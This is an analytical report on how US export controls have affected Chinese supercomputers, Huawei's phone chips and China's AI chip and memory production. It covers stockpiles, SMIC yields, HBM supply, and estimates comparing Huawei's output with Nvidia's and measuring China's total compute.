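| Sunway TaihuLight | Chinese SW26010 | April 2016 | 125.4 | 93.0 |

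(A dash means no figure.)

The length of the delay depends on when the upgrade was originally due. The Next Platform reports that NUDT had wanted the Intel version ready for the November 2015 ranking, which would make the upgrade two years late. TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* gives 2016. The later date seems more realistic, because other buyers also had to wait for Intel's Knights Landing chips. Dongarra's *International HPC Activities* reports that a Japanese machine with 8,208 of them was not due to run at full size until December 2016. An upgrade with Intel chips might well have been late too, so the refusal probably delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by between one and two years.

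Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500, judged the Matrix-2000 to be about level with Knights Landing and called this an impressive result for two years' work. The comparison is a little generous, because the Chinese chip had a theoretical speed of about 2.5 trillion calculations a second and Intel's had up to 3.5 trillion. The Chinese chip also used ordinary memory, although NUDT had said in 2015 that it would support a faster type. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, doubted that the upgraded machine would measure better than 70 or 80 petaflops. It reached 61.4 and ranked fourth in June 2018, when the American machine Summit ranked first (TOP500).

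### A chip begun before the refusal

Sunway TaihuLight had by then led the ranking for two years. It took first place in June 2016 with processors designed and made in China (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2016) and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2. Dongarra's 2016 talk lists it among the Chinese developments since the American refusal, which makes the machine look like a response to that refusal.

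The dates rule that out for the chip itself. *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2015), a paper on this type of processor, reached its journal on 13 November 2013, more than ten months before Intel stopped its support. Another paper from the same team (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2015) reached its journal on 9 October 2014 and described a finished prototype design with 4 managing cores and 256 computing cores, the same layout as TaihuLight's SW26010. The paper does not name the SW26010, but the match leaves little doubt that it describes that chip. Engineers could not have designed such a chip in the week or two after Intel's withdrawal.

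China had also run a smaller supercomputer on its own processors since 2011. Those processors closely resembled the Alpha, a discontinued design from DEC, the company whose small computers Soviet engineers had copied. The refusal may still have brought the new project more money or attention. The project's prototype chip could do just over a trillion calculations a second, and the final chip could do three trillion.

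TaihuLight was harder to use than its ranking suggests. Its processors read data from memory slowly, so they had to do about 22 calculations on each byte to stay fully busy, compared with about seven for Intel's accelerators. On a second test, which depends more on memory, the machine reached 0.3% of its theoretical speed. Dongarra reports that existing programs ran badly at first because they used only the few cores that manage the others. Ten people rewrote a 20,000-line climate program to use the whole chip, and it grew to 100,000 lines. Such work could be worthwhile, since three of the six finalists for the main supercomputing prize of 2016 had used TaihuLight.

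The American refusal was meant to slow nuclear weapons research, but outsiders can confirm little such effect. Tianhe-2 kept running on the chips it had. Its upgrade eventually added about 28 petaflops of measured speed, so NUDT went without roughly that much for a year or two. Meanwhile, TaihuLight gave the country another 93 petaflops. Nobody has shown that weapons researchers could use TaihuLight, but the Wuxi institute that developed it belonged to the Chinese military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) added that institute, together with the computer maker Sugon, only in June 2019.

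### The foreign direct product rule

A month earlier, in May 2019, BIS had listed Huawei and 68 of its foreign and Chinese affiliates. Huawei lost Google's phone services and many American components, but it could still get its most important chips, which the listing did not cover because they were not American goods. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed them in China, and TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, made them in Taiwan.

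The United States reached them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied it to Huawei in two steps:

- In May 2020 foreign factories that used certain American chipmaking equipment lost the right to make chips to Huawei's designs and send them to Huawei without a licence, as WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020) explains.
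- In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Otherwise Huawei could have bought standard chips from another Asian designer.

Whether the rule applies depends on the equipment in the factory. Equipment built outside the United States also counts if its design came directly from American technology or software. Advanced chip factories everywhere used some equipment of this kind, so a Taiwanese manufacturer could not avoid the rule by moving an order to another plant. An industry association asked BIS to exempt types of chip that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused, and said it would normally reject licence applications but would consider those for technology below 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, case by case.

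The rule gave Huawei a last chance to build up its stock. Factories could keep shipping chips already in production until 14 September 2020, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products* (2020). One company asked for two more months, but BIS refused.

### Two years on stockpiled chips

Huawei had been preparing for longer than that. According to its accounts, its inventories grew by 73% in 2019, to 167 billion yuan, though that total includes much besides phone chips. In August 2020 Richard Yu, who ran its phone business, said that production of its best phone chips would end on 15 September. Huawei has not published how many of these chips it had stored. The research firm Counterpoint concluded that the stock had run out by the third quarter of 2022, two years after the deadline.

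The stock of chips lasted that long because Huawei sold far fewer phones. Market researchers put its shipments at about 240 million in 2019 and 35 million in 2021. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper brand, to a group of Chinese buyers so that Honor could buy foreign chips again. Huawei kept the stock mainly for expensive models. The American company Qualcomm also obtained licences to sell Huawei phone chips limited to 4G, so by 2021 Huawei was selling top-priced phones without 5G.

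Huawei's annual reports show the effect on its revenue. The devices column includes tablets, laptops and watches as well as phones.

| Year | Revenue from devices (billion yuan) | Total revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 467 | 859 |
| 2020 | 483 | 891 |
| 2021 | 243 | 637 |
| 2022 | 214 | 642 |
| 2023 | 251 | 704 |

If Huawei's device revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, it would have totalled about 740 billion yuan (around $110 billion) more over the next three years. The Mexican business magazine Expansión gives a similar figure of about $30 billion a year for the worst period. The chip rule did not cause all of this shortfall. Phones without Google's services sold badly outside China from 2019, before Huawei ran short of chips. Honor's sales also stopped counting as Huawei's but remained part of the Chinese economy. On the other hand, Huawei was still growing in 2020, so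 its device revenue might otherwise have risen above that year's level.

### The return in August 2023

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds, without saying who had made its processor. The Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre-class process. The number identifies a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means more circuits in the same space and usually less power for the same work. Huawei had taken almost exactly three years from TSMC's last deliveries to replace them with domestic chips.

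SMIC made the new chip, the Kirin 9000S, with a 7-nanometre process, a generation older than the 5-nanometre process TSMC had used in 2020 for the Kirin 9000, Huawei's last stockpiled model. The best phone chip of 2023, in Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, was made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, two generations ahead of SMIC's, and was about twice as fast in common tests. Huawei had sold phones with 7-nanometre chips from TSMC in 2018, so by that measure SMIC was five years behind, although the Kirin 9000S's newer design made up some of the difference in speed.

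SMIC could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so it printed the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which costs more and risks more defects. As with TaihuLight, the work began before the denial that seemed to have prompted it. SMIC's management described a forerunner of the process to investors in February 2020, three months before the rule on Huawei's chips, and by 2022 TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. When Huawei lost access to TSMC, SMIC gained a large customer that would accept high prices and had no other supplier.

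SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips on each silicon disc that work. In September 2023 Reuters reported that some research firms put it below 50%, compared with an industry norm of 90% or more. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* cited people who put it at less than a third of TSMC's. If each disc costs the same to process, a working chip costs 1.8 times as much at a 50% yield as at 90%, and three times as much at 30%. The price of Huawei's phone, almost 7,000 yuan (about $960), could cover the extra cost. The AI chips that SMIC also makes for Huawei are much larger, so a single defect ruins more silicon.

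Amber Liu, an analyst at the research firm Canalys, told Expansión that Huawei's recovery showed Western sanctions could not destroy a giant with state backing. Huawei did survive, but few companies could have lost half their device revenue and waited three years for a substitute. Huawei's large network equipment business supported it during the wait. By the time the substitute arrived, most of the customers it had lost had bought another company's phone.

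### What Chinese buyers learned

The 2015 refusal mainly changed the Chinese state's plans. Dongarra described the new attitude as "Anything but from the US". Qian said one motive for a new national programme was to develop supercomputers with technology that China controlled, and called this a lesson from the embargo. Officials had been studying such a programme since 2014, so the refusal did not create it. But China now planned to build its next generation of supercomputers entirely without American chips.

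In 2015 Chinese computer makers still expected to use American processors in their commercial machines. A vice-president of Sugon told Scientific Computing World that July that Chinese processors were for national strategic projects and that his company would keep using chips from the American companies Intel and AMD for ordinary customers. A manager at Inspur, another large computer maker, also expected no early change. American brands had almost vanished from the list of China's hundred fastest computers by then, but the Chinese brands that replaced them still relied heavily on American processors. Lenovo's share of the list had grown partly because it bought IBM's server business in 2014.

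The later denials affected these commercial buyers directly. Sugon lost free access to American chips in June 2019, less than four years after its vice-president had planned to rely on them. Huawei's case was a stronger warning because it designed its own chips and still lost them when the United States put pressure on the factory in Taiwan that made them. To secure its supply, a Chinese company now needed a Chinese manufacturer as well as a Chinese design.

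One company that commented on the 2020 rule argued that if the United States wanted to stop Huawei from designing its own chips, it should let Huawei buy harmless American ones instead. BIS allowed this only for 4G and older technology. Selling more might have kept Huawei dependent on American suppliers for longer, but it would also have helped a company that the United States considered a security threat. Huawei would probably have kept designing chips anyway, since it had seen in 2019 how quickly the United States could order an American supplier to stop selling.

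## China's AI chips: stockpiles and home production since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales to China of chips as powerful as the A100, a 2020 model from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its return to 5G phones in 2023 required a processor of about 107 square millimetres. Its later AI chip, the Ascend 910C, has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each and eight stacks of a special memory that China could barely make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. About a third of Huawei's chips will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in.

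### Which step each control restricts

An AI chip is a package of several dies, or pieces of processed silicon. The logic dies do the calculations. A lithography machine cannot print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers put two or more logic dies side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to them and supplies the data. It is a stack of ordinary memory dies on a base die. Vertical channels through the silicon carry signals between the layers. The logic dies and the HBM sit on another piece of silicon, the interposer, which connects them with thousands of very short wires.

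An AI chip's logic dies sit idle if its memory can't supply data fast enough. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

| Step | Main American restriction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering logic dies from a foreign factory | Ban on advanced AI chips for Chinese customers | October 2022 |
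| | Stricter checks on who is ordering | January 2025 |
| Making logic dies in China | Pressure on the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced lithography machines | From 2018 |
| | Ban on other tools for advanced chips | October 2022, widened in 2023 and 2024 |
| Buying HBM | Ban on all but older types | December 2024 |
| Making HBM in China | Ban on advanced tools for the channels through the silicon | December 2024 |
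| Packaging | Many bonding machines still unrestricted | – |

For more than two years, Chinese companies could not buy the best AI chips but could still buy the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for making their own. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM market. The December 2024 ban covers all three because the Korean factories use American chipmaking tools.

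The same package restricted 24 types of chipmaking tool, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Several of them help with multipatterning, which prints fine circuits in several passes. SMIC had used this method to make Huawei's phone chips.

### Nearly three million dies from Taiwan

Huawei had been barred from ordering chips at TSMC since 2020, but front companies ordered AI dies there on its behalf. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 2.9 million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, while the older 910B uses one. Tom's Hardware, in *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, calculates that the dies were enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs.

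Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contain about two million dies. TSMC's dies could have filled all of them, even if packaging ruined one die in five. But SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so outsiders don't know how many of the finished chips used dies made in China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire thinks SMIC may have made the dies for few or none of them.

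In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the Taiwanese dies to run out by about June 2026, and SMIC to have more than enough capacity by then. If they were right, the stockpile lasted until home production could take over, unlike Huawei's earlier stock of phone chips.

The United States responded after the dies had left Taiwan. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced stricter checks for chip factories (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). Factories must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, 2025).

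### Seven million memory stacks in a month

Chinese companies bought most of their foreign HBM legally. The ban took effect on 2 December 2024, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave sellers until 31 December to comply. The press had predicted the ban for months. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the month between announcement and enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total from all foreign suppliers at 13 million.

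Epoch AI uses that total to estimate how many stacks Huawei had left. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that one chip in five fails during packaging. A 910B holds four stacks and a 910C holds eight, so once failures are counted, each finished 910B uses up five stacks on average and each finished 910C uses up ten.

| | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 10.4 |
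| Used for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs by the end of 2025 | 1.5 |
| Used for about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2025 | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining stacks could supply another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, no more than two years after the ban.

The month's notice accounts for much of that time. If the ban had applied at once, China would have had about six million stacks, and Huawei's 80% would have been 4.8 million. Huawei had used 7.6 million by the end of 2025, so the stock would have run out about a year earlier. BIS had foreseen this kind of buying in 2015, when it gave China's supercomputing centres no advance notice.

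China's requests in the 2025 trade talks suggest that the ban hurt. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Tools bought before the controls

Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking tools, helped by allies' delays in matching American export controls. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its tool controls because their governments have their own. But those governments often adopt new American rules about six months late, and sometimes never do. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese factories can rush-order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. China accounted for well over 40% of revenue at many of the major suppliers.

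CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, expected the United States to put it on the Entity List in 2024 and bought several years' worth of chipmaking tools. BIS then left it off the list. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on tools in 2024, having bought almost none in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. It uses some of the tools in its own factories and takes others apart to copy them.

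This stockpile has no fixed end date, because the tools keep working for years if their owners can get spare parts and servicing. Chinese factories can still buy useful tools legally, too. According to CSIS, the December 2024 rule restricts ASML's NXT:2000i lithography machine and more advanced models. The slightly older NXT:1980 can also make 7-nanometre chips, and in 2025 ASML could still sell it to some SMIC plants.

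### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up its sources of memory.

| Ascend model | Type of memory | Probable source | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory | CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Older HBM | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Newer HBM | CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company | 240,000 |
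| 950DT | Newer HBM | Foreign, smuggled | 80,000 |

Half the chips, the 950PRs, avoid the shortage by using memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when an AI model processes the user's text. This stage takes a lot of calculation but relatively little traffic to and from memory. Writing the answer requires reading the model's data from memory repeatedly, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles that stage. The 950PR holds as much data as a 910C but moves it only half as fast.

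These numbers are not equally reliable. The 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The 430,000 combines the 280,000 chips from the stockpile with 150,000 that Epoch AI attributes to smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold HBM to China, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative, but its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

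About two-thirds of the 750,000 chips that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depend on foreign supplies of it. If those supplies had already run out, Huawei could still have made almost a million chips, but three-quarters of them would have had slower memory.

### Why 1.5 million chips count as 880,000

Epoch AI compares chips by converting their speeds into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the theoretical speed of an Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022.

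| | Chips made in 2026 | Average speed of a chip, in H100s | Total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as fast, so its total is about 26 times Huawei's.

Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950s, have about half the speed of an H100, down from about four-fifths for the 910C they replace. McGuire takes the drop as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Huawei also cut the size of its logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are easier for SMIC to make.

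Defects fall roughly evenly across a disc of silicon, so the share of working dies shrinks exponentially as the dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a factory where 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same calculation, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with 35% of dies the size of the 950's. Such a factory would get about twice as much working silicon from each disc by making the smaller dies.

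The performance gap is probably wider in practice than in theory, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips. According to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

Chinese chips have also become more expensive. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a September 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, reports that smuggled or otherwise unofficial HBM costs several times what buyers outside China pay. The quoted price of a 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which made the 950DT roughly equal to Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. At the new price, the 950DT offers, per dollar, about half the B300's memory speed and a sixth of its computing power.

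### Where the estimates disagree

| Source | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Computing power compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all of China) | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | – |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | Falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
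| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% in 2026 |

The figures for Chinese production in 2025 differ by a factor of four, which may be partly because they count different things as Chinese. A chip that Huawei finished in 2025 could contain dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so an estimate of what Chinese factories could make by themselves would be much lower than a count of finished chips.

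The estimates for 2026 roughly agree on how many chips China could make with its own HBM. Patel and colleagues thought CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, though the chip models differ. Most of the rest of Epoch AI's total comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading AI models.

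They also estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026, or about four million H100-equivalents. By that measure, the HBM ban cut Huawei's output by more than three-quarters, even after stockpiling, smuggling and the switch to slower memory. But this estimate assumes that all of China's advanced logic capacity would have gone to Ascend chips, so the true loss is smaller. Even four million H100-equivalents would be only about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

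SemiAnalysis wants tighter controls and McGuire wants to keep the existing ones, so both have reason to show that the controls work. McGuire's high scenario partly guards against bias, because it doubles his middle estimates and Huawei's share still shrinks.

### A large share of a small market

A Chinese company can dominate its home market while making few chips by world standards. If foreign companies supplied China with only 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, Huawei's 880,000 would be 90% of the combined total but under 4% of Nvidia's output. Keeping foreign chips out raises Huawei's market share even if Huawei's output doesn't grow.

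Chinese companies still import, smuggle or rent many foreign chips. Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 60 Chinese technology executives in June 2026, and their companies planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30%, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

Chinese chips' share of spending also overstates their share of computing power, because each yuan spent on them buys less of it. If a company spent 46% of its chip budget on 950DTs at September's price and the rest on B300s at about $40,000 each, the Chinese chips would provide about an eighth of its computing power.

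### CXMT and Huawei's unnamed memory supplier

CXMT has become a large and very profitable company. Its share of world revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose from 5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later. Its three factories can now process about 300,000 silicon wafers a month. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that CXMT could process 500,000 a month by 2028, about 15% of the world total.

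HBM is harder to make. Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains that it requires good memory dies, a base die to route the signals, and precise packaging to join them. In late 2025 he estimated that CXMT was three generations behind in memory dies and more than two behind in HBM.

CXMT has since given Huawei samples of HBM3 and several Chinese chip designers samples of the newer HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in late November. But only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's, and in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. CXMT planned limited production by the end of the year and is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai.

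Tom's Hardware concludes that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, and that nobody has confirmed any production at XMC. That casts doubt on Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will make 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM this year. Without those chips, Huawei's total would fall from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 760,000. The comparison with Nvidia would hardly change, but home production of HBM would have started at least a year later than expected.

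The question is harder to settle because Huawei sells memory under its own names, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, without saying who manufactures it. Huawei describes both as HBM, but Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR because a picture said to show the chip has the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

CXMT also has a financial reason not to hurry. It made a gross margin of almost 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026, mostly from ordinary memory. A wafer used for HBM may earn it less, because most of the stacks fail. The Chinese government could still tell it to put AI first.

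### SMIC's capacity and Chinese lithography

Memory now limits Huawei more than logic dies do. SMIC does not publish its capacity for advanced chips (7 nanometres and below), but Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the 35% yield in the example above, Huawei's Ascend 950s for 2026 would need between 4,000 and 5,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of the 2026 forecast.

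SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. But much of the growth came from supporting parts such as power chips and controllers, so these company-wide figures are weak evidence about the supply of AI chips.

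SMIC's bigger problem is still lithography. It cannot get extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use very short-wavelength light, so it relies on multipatterning, which means exposing the same layer several times with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Lithography expert Chris Mack told Tom's Hardware (*China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*) that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper when four or more are needed. Each extra exposure also has to line up with the earlier ones, and misalignment makes more chips fail.

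China has started making its own DUV machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a Reuters story from July 2026, reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, though they still needed testing and did not match ASML's. One of the teams Aishengna absorbed came from Yuliangsheng, which co-developed a DUV machine that SMIC is testing. Stanciuc (2026), retelling the *Financial Times* in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that this machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML. If this is right, China still depends on a foreign supplier for the machine's most demanding part.

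A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, built partly from components of old ASML machines. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

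In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source of just over 15 watts. An earlier generation of ASML's machines produced 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The start-up also seems to measure its power before much of the light is lost inside the machine, which would make the true gap wider. It expects to bring the technology to market in another three to five years.

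### Why the limit moves from memory to the chips themselves

Epoch AI also forecast what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, assuming no stockpiles, smuggling or slower memory. It split Nvidia's lead into the difference in how much usable HBM each company has and the difference in how much computing power each gets per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
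| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

In 2026 almost all the gap comes from memory. By 2028 CXMT should be making far more high-bandwidth memory, and the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter almost as much as memory. The forecast puts Huawei's output at about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, only slightly more than its actual output in 2026, because growing home production mainly replaces the exhausted stockpile. Nvidia's output grows about fourfold over the same period, to nearly 100 million.

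Huawei's chips fall further behind because SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei nevertheless plans to double the speed with each new Ascend generation, releasing the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, which uses more silicon and makes defects more likely. The 970 should be roughly as fast as Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

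In the long term, Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking logic dies on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is using the method in a phone chip first. If phone chips had the 70% yield in the earlier example, about half of two-die stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

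Huawei also connects up to 8,192 chips into one system, far more than Nvidia does. This lets weak chips work together on a large model, but it does not increase the total computing power that Huawei can make in a year.

### What would prove the forecasts wrong

More Chinese HBM would help Huawei, but probably not enough to bring its output close to Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, a fifth of the total capacity Morgan Stanley predicts for the company. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65% of the resulting memory. If CXMT made only HBM and sold it all to Huawei, Huawei's output would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's to about 8%. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

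The forecasts are more vulnerable to a change in the kind of memory AI needs. If AI developers found that chips like the 950PR were good enough for most of their work, Huawei would no longer have to wait for HBM. With all of SMIC's expected advanced capacity in 2027 and a 35% yield, Huawei could make roughly ten million H100-equivalents a year. This is an upper limit, since SMIC would have to stop making all other advanced chips and packaging supply would have to keep up.

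Nothing in Huawei's published plans suggests such a switch. But the price of a 950PR has risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, so buyers evidently want it. If Huawei sold several million of these chips in 2027, the 1% forecast would be badly wrong.

Epoch AI assumes that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. That assumption would be in doubt if the Shenzhen prototype produced working chips by 2028, though building enough machines for mass production would probably still take years.

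The forecasts could also overestimate Huawei's output. They assume that CXMT's HBM production grows sixfold in 2026 and more than triples again by 2028. Once the 950DT is on sale, independent engineers can take one apart and often identify who made the memory. If they still find only Korean HBM in late 2027, Huawei's output will probably have fallen, because by then Huawei should have used up the stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024.

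## Chinese AI developers under the chip shortage

Chinese AI developers can use about three times as much computing power as Chinese-designed chips provide. They bought some foreign chips legally before the United States banned each model, they buy others from smugglers, and they rent more in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up these sources as of about the end of 2025.

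| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 190,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | About 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Almost half of the legally bought computing power comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits and sold in China until April 2025. An H20 has only 15% of an H100's calculating speed but moves data to and from memory quickly. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models that answer users, so the table understates how useful these chips are.

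### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the computing power inside China. Court cases and press reports account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends on how much smuggling went unnoticed, and Epoch AI allows for anywhere from 10% to 80% of all smuggling having been detected. A single new case can therefore change such an estimate, as when ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after one American indictment.

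Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest alleged smuggling case. That is well below either total, but the comparison covers only one country.

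The figure for rented chips is the largest in the table and the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much they rent to Chinese customers, and none would say. Its figures imply that rented chips make up 36% of China's total. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that the share would be about 24% by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027 (UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*).

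Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's stock at 9% without rented chips and 14% with them. The two results are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk uses some of Epoch AI's data.

A country's total supply of chips may matter less than how many a single developer can bring together. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the best American laboratories. In its assessment, China could already match the largest training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but would struggle once a single model needed millions. The largest sites have since grown a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the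 capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The H200s that China would not import

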